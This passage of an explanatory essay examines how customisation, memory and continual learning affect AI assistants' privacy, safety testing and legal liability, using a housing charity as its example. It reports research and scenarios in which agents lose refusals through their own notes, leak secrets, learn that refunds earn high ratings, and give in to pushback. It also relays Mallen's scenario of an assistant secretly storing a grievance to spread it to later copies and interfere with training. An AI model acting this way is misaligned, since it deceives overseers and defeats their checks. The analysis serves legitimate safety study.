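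The upload can be lawful without her consent, because consent is only one of several legal bases. But the charity generally has to tell tenants what kinds of organisation receive their data, and stricter rules apply to information about health. A privacy notice that mentions "our IT suppliers" might meet the legal requirement, but it gives a tenant little idea that a chatbot processes her file.

The tenant makes her request to the charity, which is the data controller, meaning that it decides why and how to use the data. The developer is usually a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Anthropic describes its services for businesses in these terms. If a caseworker has used her personal account, the charity's contract doesn't cover the copy in that account, and the manager can't see or delete it.

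Deleting an original file is easier than removing all the material derived from it. OpenAI schedules a deleted project file for permanent removal within 30 days. Deleting a chat does not delete files that the user saved separately from it, and disconnecting a mailbox does not delete the chats, saved files and memories that came from it. To remove everything, the manager has to search each of these places.

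Notes and summaries are harder to find, because they may not contain the tenant's name. A search for "Mrs Shah" won't turn up "the tenant in Flat 4 stopped paying in May". Lin and colleagues point out that deleting a source doesn't delete what the software derived from it, such as summaries, revised instructions and skills. They also warn that the system may still hold a fact that the assistant doesn't mention. To find this material, the charity needs a record of which notes came from which documents, the same record that helps with poisoned memories.

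If the charity made an adapter from the tenant's file alone, it can delete that adapter. If it made the adapter from many files, it has to make a new one without hers. That takes seconds with a hypernetwork, but ordinary fine-tuning requires another training run.

Removing a chat's effect from a large model trained on millions of chats is expensive. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic won't train future models on it, but the data stays in finished models and in training runs that have already begun. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which adjusts a model to remove the effect of particular training data. Successful removal is hard to verify, because a model that no longer repeats a fact in tests may still repeat it when someone words the question differently.

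Regulators have disagreed about whether the right to erasure applies to a model's weights. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights contain no records about anyone. On that view, people could demand changes to the training data or the model's output, but not to the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, took a stricter view. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. The Board added that regulators can order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model if milder measures aren't enough.

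The Board's test would probably give different results for an adapter and a general model. A general model may have trained on a tenant's letter once among trillions of tokens and retained nothing recognisable. An adapter made from her file is meant to reproduce what is in it, and CLIK's adapters usually did. The charity should therefore protect and delete an adapter made from case notes as it would a copy of those notes.

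### Keeping the documents on the charity's own machines

The charity could avoid many of these problems by running a model on its own computer. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called Coco that works partly this way. Its Observer component watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. Screenshots can capture very private data, such as bank statements and messages from friends. The Observer ran on a single machine, either a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer built for AI, or a PC with an RTX 5090 graphics card.

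Watching the screen constantly takes a lot of computing power, so Coco skips screenshots that have barely changed and postpones training until the user is idle. In a week-long study with ten people, its score for timing its offers of help (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.199 to 0.515, though it still mistimed or missed many offers.

Coco's screenshots stay on the machine, but the Observer passes notes about the user to a second component that does the work. If that component runs in the cloud, the notes leave the machine. Likewise, any agent that keeps its files on a laptop but uses a developer's model over the internet sends the developer whatever it retrieves as context. Lin and colleagues also warn about systems that keep conversations on the device but upload summaries or skills drawn from them.

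A fully local assistant would keep the case notes from any developer, but the charity would have to buy a powerful computer and probably use a weaker model. It would also become responsible for backups, security updates and the computer's physical security. A small organisation might well do these things worse than a large cloud company.

Another approach is to send less data. Maeda and colleagues' system, Puda, turns a person's browsing history into keywords or into broad categories from a fixed list. When a travel-planning agent received only the categories, a language model gave its plans 97.2% of the score they got with the detailed history. The agent also received a short profile of the user in both cases, so the scores didn't depend on the history alone. Puda also sent the detailed history to a cloud model to choose the categories, because the researchers judged that many current on-device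 models couldn't handle so much text.

Broad categories may be enough for planning a holiday, but a caseworker needs dates and sums of money. The charity could instead replace names with case numbers before uploading, and keep the list that links them on its own computer. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but someone could still recognise a tenant whose file mentions triplets and a fire in March. Software that replaces names automatically will also miss some.

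### Answering without revealing any one record

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee about what an answer can reveal. *Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a model that has private examples in its context, such as old emails to imitate when drafting a new one. If two sets of examples differ in one item, the probability of any given answer differs between them by a factor of at most e^ε (about 2.7 when ε is 1), apart from a small allowance for rare exceptions. A reader of the answer therefore can't learn much about whether a particular email was among the examples.

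To achieve this, the software runs the model separately on each example and limits how strongly any one of them can favour a word. It adds up the results and picks the next token at random, with probabilities

P(token i) ∝ exp( σ · sᵢ / 2γ )

Here sᵢ is the total support for token i, γ is the most that any one example can change that total, and σ sets the strength of the privacy guarantee for a single token. Changing one example can alter the exponential by a factor of at most e^(σ/2). The sum that turns these values into probabilities can change by at most the same factor, so the probability of any token changes by a factor of at most e^σ. A smaller σ gives more privacy but makes the choice of tokens more random.

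With 20 emails, the software has to run the model 20 times for every token, although the runs can happen at the same time. Longer answers reveal more, so an answer 100 times as long needs a σ about a tenth as large to keep the same overall guarantee. Even so, across five sets of tests, which included maths problems and questions about images, the method was on average more than 30 percentage points more accurate than earlier private methods.

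The guarantee covers a single example, but a tenant may appear in several. According to Lin and colleagues, the standard conversion for a fact that affects k records multiplies ε by k. If ε is 1 and a tenant appears in five emails, the guaranteed limit rises from a factor of e (about 2.7) to e⁵ (about 148), which guarantees very little. The charity could treat each tenant's whole file as one example, but the software would then have to fit the file into a single run.

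Differential privacy also leaves the emails visible to whoever runs the model, but it protects them from people who read the answers. It might therefore suit a public assistant that has learned from old cases how the charity usually replies to a notice to leave. It would not help a caseworker who needs the date of one tenant's hearing, because the method is designed to keep any single record from having much effect on the answer.

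## Whether tests before release still describe the assistant in use

Testers examine a model before release without the charity's handbook, its case notes or anything the assistant has stored about its caseworkers. The argument for doubting their results has three premises:

1. A test result carries over only if the tested system and the system in use are alike in whatever the test measured.
2. Customisation changes some of the behaviour that the tests measure.
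3. Nobody can test every customised version.

If all three are true, results from before release do not by themselves vouch for the assistant in use.

### How alike the two systems have to be

The first premise is too strict if "alike" means identical. The charity added its handbook to change the assistant's answers about notices to leave. Even so, the result of a test of whether the model helps people make weapons could still hold, and a small change in that behaviour might not matter.

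Pinsker's inequality limits how much customisation can change the chance of any kind of answer, such as a harmful one. The chance can differ between the original and customised models by at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for their answers. In the earlier example of context distillation, training reduced the divergence to about 0.04, which allows a difference of up to √0.02, or about 14 percentage points. A model that gave harmful answers in 1% of tests could therefore give them up to 15% of the time after customisation.

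To guarantee a rate of no more than 2%, D would have to be 0.0002 or less. A customised model could easily stay that close to the original on requests for weapons, because the handbook has nothing to do with them, but a model that close on housing questions would hardly have learned the handbook. A useful limit therefore has to cover each kind of request separately.

### What happens as notes pile up

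Customisation changes behaviour that developers test, but the size of the change varies greatly between models. The experiments with user profiles compared assistants with and without personal text at a single point in time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) followed assistants as harmless notes accumulated.

The researchers ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox. Violations, such as leaking private details or making an unauthorised promise, mounted whether or not the agent had a memory, because the mail became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Counting violations over time would therefore not have isolated the effect of memory, so the researchers used a fixed set of 40 test questions. They replayed the exchanges in blocks of 200, and after each block they froze the memory and asked the questions without letting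 the assistant store anything from them. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe part to a stored note.

In a fictional medical practice and university office, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% with memory systems that searched widely and kept notes for a long time. With a system that favoured recent exchanges, it stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. Everyday rates would be lower, because the researchers chose questions that at least one memory system had failed in a pilot. With randomly chosen questions, the rate also rose, but it was lower.

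Many of the failures came from mixing up information about different people. One memory system summarised two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant answered £20,000. The charity's assistant could combine two tenants' payment plans in the same way.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also filled the memories of two agents, OpenClaw and SecLaw, with up to 20,000 tokens of routine programming notes. The agents then did 20 jobs in which they could read passwords and similar secrets but should never have revealed them. In all seven combinations of model and agent, leaks became more common as the notes grew, and no agent pointed out the problem. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, which is only two and six of the 20 jobs.

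An agent's own notes can also weaken its refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. With these notes in its context and its weights unchanged, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

In one experiment, a customer-service agent learned from simulated customers' ratings over 100 rounds, and researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed, so a test at round 50 would not have revealed the problem. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

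Remembered preferences can also affect how an agent uses its tools. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 105 scenarios where a remembered trait, such as impatience or concern about cost, was irrelevant to the task. The models chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the scenarios to provoke these errors. In ordinary use, an agent that remembers that a caseworker likes to save money might send court papers by a slower post.

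Two copies of an assistant can diverge while doing the same work. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave web agents two kinds of memory and ran each experiment three times. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. When easier tasks came first, one method raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a gain too small to rule out chance. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the rate fell by 4.5 points. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that order affected safety less than the notes' contents did, but neither result suggests that one charity can rely on another's test.

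The best objection to the second premise is that people can remove an assistant's notes and files, which makes it close again to the one the developer tested. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past successes, and several leading models then acted against the interests of users or others in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven did so without the records. But somebody has to notice a reason to remove the text, and the agents in the password tests gave no sign of one.

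### Testing with invented users

Taken literally, the third premise is true. A shared project can change with every chat, and Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues conclude in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that nobody can test a system after every step if it adapts often and separately for each user. But developers can test a sample of versions, using invented documents and memories.

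*MemAudit* (2026) uses simulated users, each with 31 hidden features, including skills, knowledge and how they like to receive help. Because the researchers set these features in advance, they can check exactly what an assistant has worked out about a user without exposing anyone's private life. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a test in which developers take the openings of real chats, with identifying details removed, and have a new model write the next reply. This covers situations that testers might never think of, but a single reply can't show how six months of note-taking would affect the assistant.

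In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that a developer could invent a memory as large as a real one but probably couldn't reproduce the long chain of causes behind it. In a real memory, each note has influenced what the assistant did, how people responded and which later notes survived. Pulipaka and colleagues concede that the memories in their PersistBench test may lack the chaos and ambiguity of real histories. *DynamicMem* (2026) gives its invented users chains of connected events, but it may still lack rare behaviour that real logs would contain.

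Mallen is probably right about long deployments, but simulation can produce some of this history. The refund habit grew out of the agent's own action and a customer's response to it, and it appeared within 100 simulated rounds. A habit that takes two years and a hundred caseworkers to form would be much harder to reproduce.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running assistants through many long simulated histories and pausing the learning at intervals to test them. Developers could use the results to train a program that forecasts how an assistant in use will change. The researchers admit that these forecasts could fail for two reasons. Tiny differences between copies of an assistant might grow exponentially, as they do in weather. If a difference doubled with every session, measuring the starting point twice as accurately would extend the forecast by just one session. An assistant might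 also have several stable patterns of behaviour, so even if every simulation settled into a good one, an assistant in use could settle into a bad one. Nobody yet knows how far either problem affects real assistants.

The argument therefore supports only a limited conclusion. A release test is still good evidence about behaviour that the charity's files are unlikely to affect, such as help with weapons, but it is poor evidence about how discreet the assistant is or how readily it agrees with a caseworker, because experiments have shown that notes can change both. To assess those two traits, someone has to test the assistant with the charity's own material loaded.

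### The coding assistant that stops refusing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change as people use it. CodeBot passes its release tests, which include refusing to write malware. After release, some users push back when it refuses, saying they are security professionals who need the code to test a client's defences. Many of them are telling the truth. CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies its users, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. The result of its refusal test no longer describes how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

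A reward based on satisfaction would teach CodeBot to give in to people who push back whether or not they are honest, because a criminal who gets his malware is satisfied too and the reward leaves out the harm. The Initiative's explanation, that CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, is therefore not needed. Suppose that helping an honest user is worth 1 and helping a criminal is worth −1,000. If 99% of the people who push back are honest, giving in is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 on average, so CodeBot should keep refusing. If only satisfaction counts, giving in is worth 1.

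Much of this could happen without any change to the weights.

| Step | Possible with frozen weights? |
|---|---|
| A user pushes back and CodeBot gives in | Yes, within one conversation |
| CodeBot gives in sooner to the same user next time | Yes, if it stores a note that she works in security |
| It gives in sooner to her colleagues | Yes, if they share its notes |
| It gives in sooner to strangers everywhere | Only if all users share one memory |
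| The change survives the deletion of every note | No |

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured the first of these steps by putting further pressure on agents that had refused a dangerous request. Claude Opus 4.6 later complied after 8% of its refusals, and Mistral Large 3 after 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 10% or lower. A test that stops at the first refusal would miss this difference. For the steps that depend on notes, Shao and colleagues' coding agent lost nearly half its refusals because of its notes, although these came from fixing bugs and not from arguments about malware.

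Changes to the weights can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained on tasks they had set themselves. All of them became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. In the two models followed over time, safety declined gradually. In January 2026, the Initiative thought that large-scale learning of CodeBot's kind was still some way off for leading models. Two months later, Cursor described retraining Composer on its users' reactions, but unlike CodeBot's imaginary developer, it tested each checkpoint before release.

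### How an assistant's values might drift

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, Subramani and Arike ask whether learning after release could change an assistant's values (what it favours when its aims conflict) as well as its habits. Their post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* begins with the developer's loss of control over what the model learns. In post-training, developers choose the examples and can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but after release the model learns from whatever work people give it. The post compares this to employees who bill by the hour and gradually become less honest about how they spend their time.

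An assistant might also change its values by reflecting on them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses "value systematization" to describe how an agent comes to see its existing values as cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians do this when they treat honesty and kindness as ways of increasing welfare. An assistant that tries to be both honest and reassuring might notice the conflict while drafting a letter to a tenant, and conclude that reassurance matters more. If the assistant has memory, it could save that conclusion and apply it to every later letter, rather than losing it when the chat ends. Ngo acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether assistants will question their overall aims in this way or only their methods.

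Assistants that share a memory could also pass values to one another. Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives an assistant a reason to leave notes that instil the same desire in later copies. In Mallen's example, an assistant dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and secretly records this in a memory that people can't read. Later copies adopt this grievance and may eventually care enough to interfere with the training of future models.

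So far, these are mostly arguments from analogy. The refund agent is a small example of an assistant learning the wrong lesson while in use. The post's closest real case of spread between copies is a set of chatbot personas, documented by Adele Lopez, that persuaded users to share text recreating them in other chats. These personas depended on users to spread, and Mallen calls direct spread through memory speculative.

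According to the post, all these risks are much more severe if the updates are unreadable and unbounded. Unbounded updates can move the assistant arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. If the assistant learns by writing text, a person or a program can read a new principle, see it spreading and delete it. Text is more dangerous in one respect, because an agent could copy its own files and start another agent from them far more easily than it could steal a model's weights. Subramani and Arike think companies are somewhat unlikely to release assistants with unreadable, unbounded learning to the public. However, they expect open-source versions, and if those prove much more capable, companies may feel pressure to follow.

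They also expect some benefits from continual learning. Readable notes would give people and monitoring software more to check than the assistant's answers alone. Developers might be able to correct a bad habit soon after it appeared, and an honest assistant that remembered its past actions could explain them better.

Their preference for readable notes seems right, but a readable note can still mislead. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can change the strength of a preference. After several rewrites, "prefers letters" might become "refuses phone calls", and a manager who had never seen the original would have no reason to question it.

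### Keeping test results up to date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a model to stay within some measurable distance of its tested version, with an automatic new test if it drifts too far. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss gradual drift. Suppose refusals fall by 0.2 points with each update, and a new test is triggered only if a version is more than 1 point worse than the one before. After 50 updates, refusals have fallen by 10 points without triggering a test. If the developer compares each version with the original instead, the sixth update triggers one.

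For notes, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes comparing the embedding of the current memory with that of an unchanged reference record. This might catch a gradual change of subject, but "promise tenants an outcome" and "never promise tenants an outcome" could well have similar embeddings. Another proposal, in *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, is to let the learning model write an answer until its probabilities differ too much from the original model's, and then have the original model write the rest. The post presents this as a starting point for research.

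Logs help people find the cause of a problem afterwards. If the assistant keeps notes, a log can show what it added, when, and from which document. If its weights are updated, a log can list the conversations used in the update but not what the model learned from them.

Resets are simple when the customisation is text. Mallen suggests clearing memories periodically, or giving each copy its own memory so that a bad habit can't spread. The charity could keep its facts in the case files and regularly clear only the assistant's notes to itself, so that a reset doesn't erase a tenant's payment plan. Even then, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that a fault may survive in a saved skill, undetected by current tests.

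Partial repairs have worked less well. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. For one of the models that had trained itself, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would have been more dependable, but it would have erased everything useful the model had learned since.

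Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that repeated tests are expensive and that an assistant that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method avoids the second problem for assistants that keep notes, because their assistants couldn't store anything from the test questions. The charity could similarly test a copy of its project and then delete the copy.

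Testing the assistant would take a fair number of questions. If it passes 20 independent tests with no failures, its true failure rate could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 tests with no failures. Nobody at the charity has time to write 300 model answers, but Chan recommends metamorphic testing, which doesn't require them. The tester changes something that should make no difference and checks that the answer stays the same. For example, a manager could ask about the same notice with two different landlords' names, or with and without the assistant's notes about the caseworker.

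Software can also check the notes just before the assistant uses them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks for signs that a retrieved note belongs to a different person or situation. It caught 97% of violations in the medical tests and 98% in the university ones. But judging by its overall scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, so it may be better suited to a product that silently leaves out doubtful notes than to one that interrupts a caseworker with every warning.

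The remaining proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a stable component, separate from the parts that can change. The Initiative would like learning models to work this way, but in today's models the same weights hold both safety training and everything else. Chan compares the goal to the philosopher W. V. Quine's web of beliefs, in which experience easily alters the outer beliefs but rarely the core ones. Nobody has a reliable way to build this separation into a language model. Leaving the original weights untouched, as notes and adapters do, doesn't guarantee that safety behaviour survives. Shao and colleagues' coding agent had the same weights throughout and still lost nearly half its refusals.

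A fixed part therefore protects most when it is outside the model. If ordinary software stops the assistant from sending email after it has read a stranger's letter, the block works the same way whatever the assistant has written in its notes. The charity can test the block once and rely on the result until somebody changes the software.

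## Who answers for a customised assistant in law

Suppose the charity's assistant leaves out the handbook's exception about court hearings, and a tenant misses her hearing and loses her home. She would probably claim against the charity, because it gave her the advice. It is less clear whether the charity could hold OpenAI partly responsible, since OpenAI made the model but had never seen the handbook.

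Product safety law usually holds the manufacturer responsible for a product's design and the user responsible for how they use it. This works for a lift, because the building's owner doesn't redesign it, but less well for a customised assistant, which is partly the user's own work and may change every week.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules on which duties fall on each side. It doesn't generally apply to a charity that works only in Britain, so suppose this one opens an office in Dublin.

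### Providers and deployers

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. OpenAI is therefore the provider of ChatGPT, and the charity is a deployer.

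Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, exam marking or deciding who gets public benefits, and few apply to other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and have competent people oversee it. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that a system's evolution in principle "does not have legal implications", although substantial changes to a high-risk system may.

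Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk often depends on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. But the provider of a general assistant intends it for almost any use, so users largely determine what it is for.

### Uploading a handbook

The Dublin office remains a deployer when it loads the handbook into a shared ChatGPT project. Advising tenants isn't on the high-risk list, so the charity's main duty under the Act is to support its staff's understanding of AI. If the charity put the assistant on its website under its own name, it would probably become the provider of that chatbot. It would then have to make sure tenants knew they were talking to a machine.

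The Act's definitions also distinguish reading from training. Training data is used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which in a language model are the weights. Input data is what the system receives to produce an output. A handbook is input data in a project but training data in fine-tuning. In a high-risk system, the provider answers for the quality of training data, while the deployer must keep the input data it controls relevant and representative. An out-of-date page could therefore be either side's responsibility, depending on whether it was supplied in a project or used in fine-tuning.

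### Fine-tuning a model

The charity might instead download a model and fine-tune it on the handbook. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, whose providers must document them and publish a summary of the training content. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible when somebody else modifies such a model.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The guidelines' practical test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

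The charity would be far below that threshold. For a given model, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the developer trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, the threshold is equivalent to training on about 10 trillion. The handbook has 50,000 tokens, so the charity would have to train on it 200 million times to reach the threshold. By contrast, the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind Cursor's Composer 2, so Cursor's own training took about three times as much as the base model's, or about nine times the threshold.

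The test is easy to apply, but it measures the effort put into a modification rather than its effect. A few dozen examples can remove much of a model's safety training. The threshold is only indicative, so regulators could still consider what a small modification did.

An exemption also covers models that an organisation uses only internally, unless the model is essential to a service for other people, affects individuals' rights or poses systemic risk (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). A model that helps caseworkers advise tenants might well not qualify, though the charity is so far below the threshold that it doesn't need the exemption. It may become the provider of the assistant it has built around the model, but that role brings few duties for ordinary housing advice.

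California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a computing threshold, covering developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release such a model or a substantially modified version of one, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law doesn't cover a charity with a fine-tuned model, and it isn't aimed at harms like bad housing advice.

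### Ranking applicants for the council

The earlier example of an ordinary ChatGPT project involves no fine-tuning. The city council has more applicants for social housing than homes, and it asks the charity to rank the applicants by urgency. The manager uploads the application forms and adds one sentence to the project's instructions, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The legal position is very different. The high-risk list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives an example almost identical to this case, a system that ranks applicants for social housing by factors such as income, household size and urgency.

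According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who makes an AI system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider, even if the system is general-purpose. OpenAI would then stop being the provider of "that specific AI system" but keep its duties for the underlying model. The charity could therefore take on most of a manufacturer's duties by typing one sentence that gives its assistant a high-risk purpose, although training new weights added almost nothing to its duties.

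OpenAI would have to help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and giving the charity access for testing. It could avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The charity would then have a provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out, and it would be sensible to turn down the council's request or use a different product. Schnurr notes that another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what help they will give, with no such opt-out. It isn't clear whether this second duty would bind OpenAI if it had opted out of the first.

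Small differences in the task can also change whether an assistant is high-risk. On the Commission's reading, a chatbot that tells a benefits officer an applicant's age is exempt, and so is one that summarises medical reports, provided the officer reviews the information. A chatbot that answers the officer's legal questions about that applicant's case is high-risk, because its answers influence the decision. The same assistant could easily be used for all three tasks.

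An assistant may come to be used for a high-risk task without anyone deciding that it should be. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and people in the personnel department start using it to summarise CVs and then to compare candidates. If that is enough to make the company a provider, many employers will become providers without knowing it. If it isn't, the assistant can influence who gets a job without any of the Act's checks. Similarly, caseworkers at the charity might ask the assistant whom to see first, and the council might later begin to copy their list. An agent could also take on a high-risk task by itself as part of a larger job. Schnurr thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to that case because it is written on the assumption that somebody chose the purpose.

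### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties for the ranking tool applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025, with new bans on sexual images made without consent and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
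| Staff understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and public benefits | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

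The July amendments also specified the help that an original provider must give a new one, and allowed fines for failing to give it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, it is the lower of the two.

Systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply get a further exemption, which lasts until somebody significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the charity began ranking applicants in January 2027, it might have no high-risk duties even in 2028. It would be unwise to count on the exemption for that long, because OpenAI replaces the models in ChatGPT every few months, and a regulator might regard a new model as a significant change in design. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws already apply to the ranking.

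### Changes after the assessment

A high-risk system that has passed its assessment must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3, such a modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another person or organisation makes such a change, they become the new provider.

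Schnurr tests the definition on a shop chain that has bought a system for ranking job applicants. If the chain adds video analysis and starts using the system for internal promotions, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the personnel department only lowers the shortlist cut-off on a settings page. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. The seller might also replace the underlying model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. In both cases, much depends on whether the original assessment allowed for the change.

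Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that goes on learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording doesn't mention weights, so it could also cover an assistant that changes by writing notes to itself. The Act's definition of training data is narrower, so an assistant may count as learning under the Act even if no one trains it.

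Article 15, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become inputs for its later work. Suppose the ranking assistant keeps its past rankings as examples. In March it puts large families near the bottom because the council has no large homes free. By June several are free, but the assistant follows its earlier rankings and still puts large families near the bottom. For the charity, complying could mean not letting the assistant store its rankings.

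Schnurr suggests that regulators could catch gradual drift by requiring a periodic check on the total effect of many small updates, but warns that this would add to the cost of compliance.

### The insurance agent

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, uses a hypothetical case to show how learning after release complicates liability. A developer builds a model with effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company retrains it as a tool for the insurance industry. The tool keeps learning as an insurance agent uses it, and the agent unintentionally causes it to discriminate illegally against clients.

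The argument for holding the agent liable is that the tool didn't discriminate until the agent used it. But the agent didn't intend the discrimination and probably doesn't know how to test for it. The developer knows far more about models and took precautions, but it no longer controls what its model has become. The software company chose to adapt a general model to an industry with its own risks and laws, so it should have foreseen the danger of discrimination.

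Wilf-Townsend doesn't choose between them. The choice is difficult because the companies that know most about models today also largely control what those models can do, which makes them obvious targets for regulation, but learning in use would move some of that control to people who know much less. Responsibility is easier to assign when a user deliberately trains a model to break the law, but even then the user may be hard to find or unable to pay.

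The cost of prevention is a reason to put much of the burden on the software company. Suppose a good test for discrimination costs €100,000 in expert work to design and €200 to run. If the company designs one test for 1,000 agents, the cost is €300 each. An agent working alone would pay €100,200. The company can't see what each copy of the tool has learned unless it monitors the agents' work, which would expose their clients' details. It could instead build the test into the tool and require agents to run it every month. An agent who ignored a failed test would then deserve a good share of the blame. The developer would still answer for faults the model had when it was supplied.

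The AI Act would probably divide responsibility in a similar way if the tool priced life or health insurance, which it classes as high-risk. The software company would be the provider and would have to guard against feedback loops. An agent who only used the tool as instructed would probably remain a deployer, since the company had built the learning into it. These duties wouldn't apply if the tool priced car insurance, which isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

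The Act's duties and fines don't compensate the clients. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and takes account of its ability to keep learning. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer. But the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, and neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough for a claim. The clients would have to rely on discrimination law, and would most likely claim against whoever refused or overcharged them.

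### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to medical software in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

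For example, a company might sell software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided each version finds at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the approved version. If the company wants the software to look for tumours too, it must submit a new application.

Article 43's exemption for planned learning is based on a similar idea. However, the FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, while under the AI Act the provider of a system for ranking housing applicants carries out its own conformity assessment, with no outside body involved. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and that a broad one saves them trouble later. The charity would set its own limits and judge whether it had kept to them.

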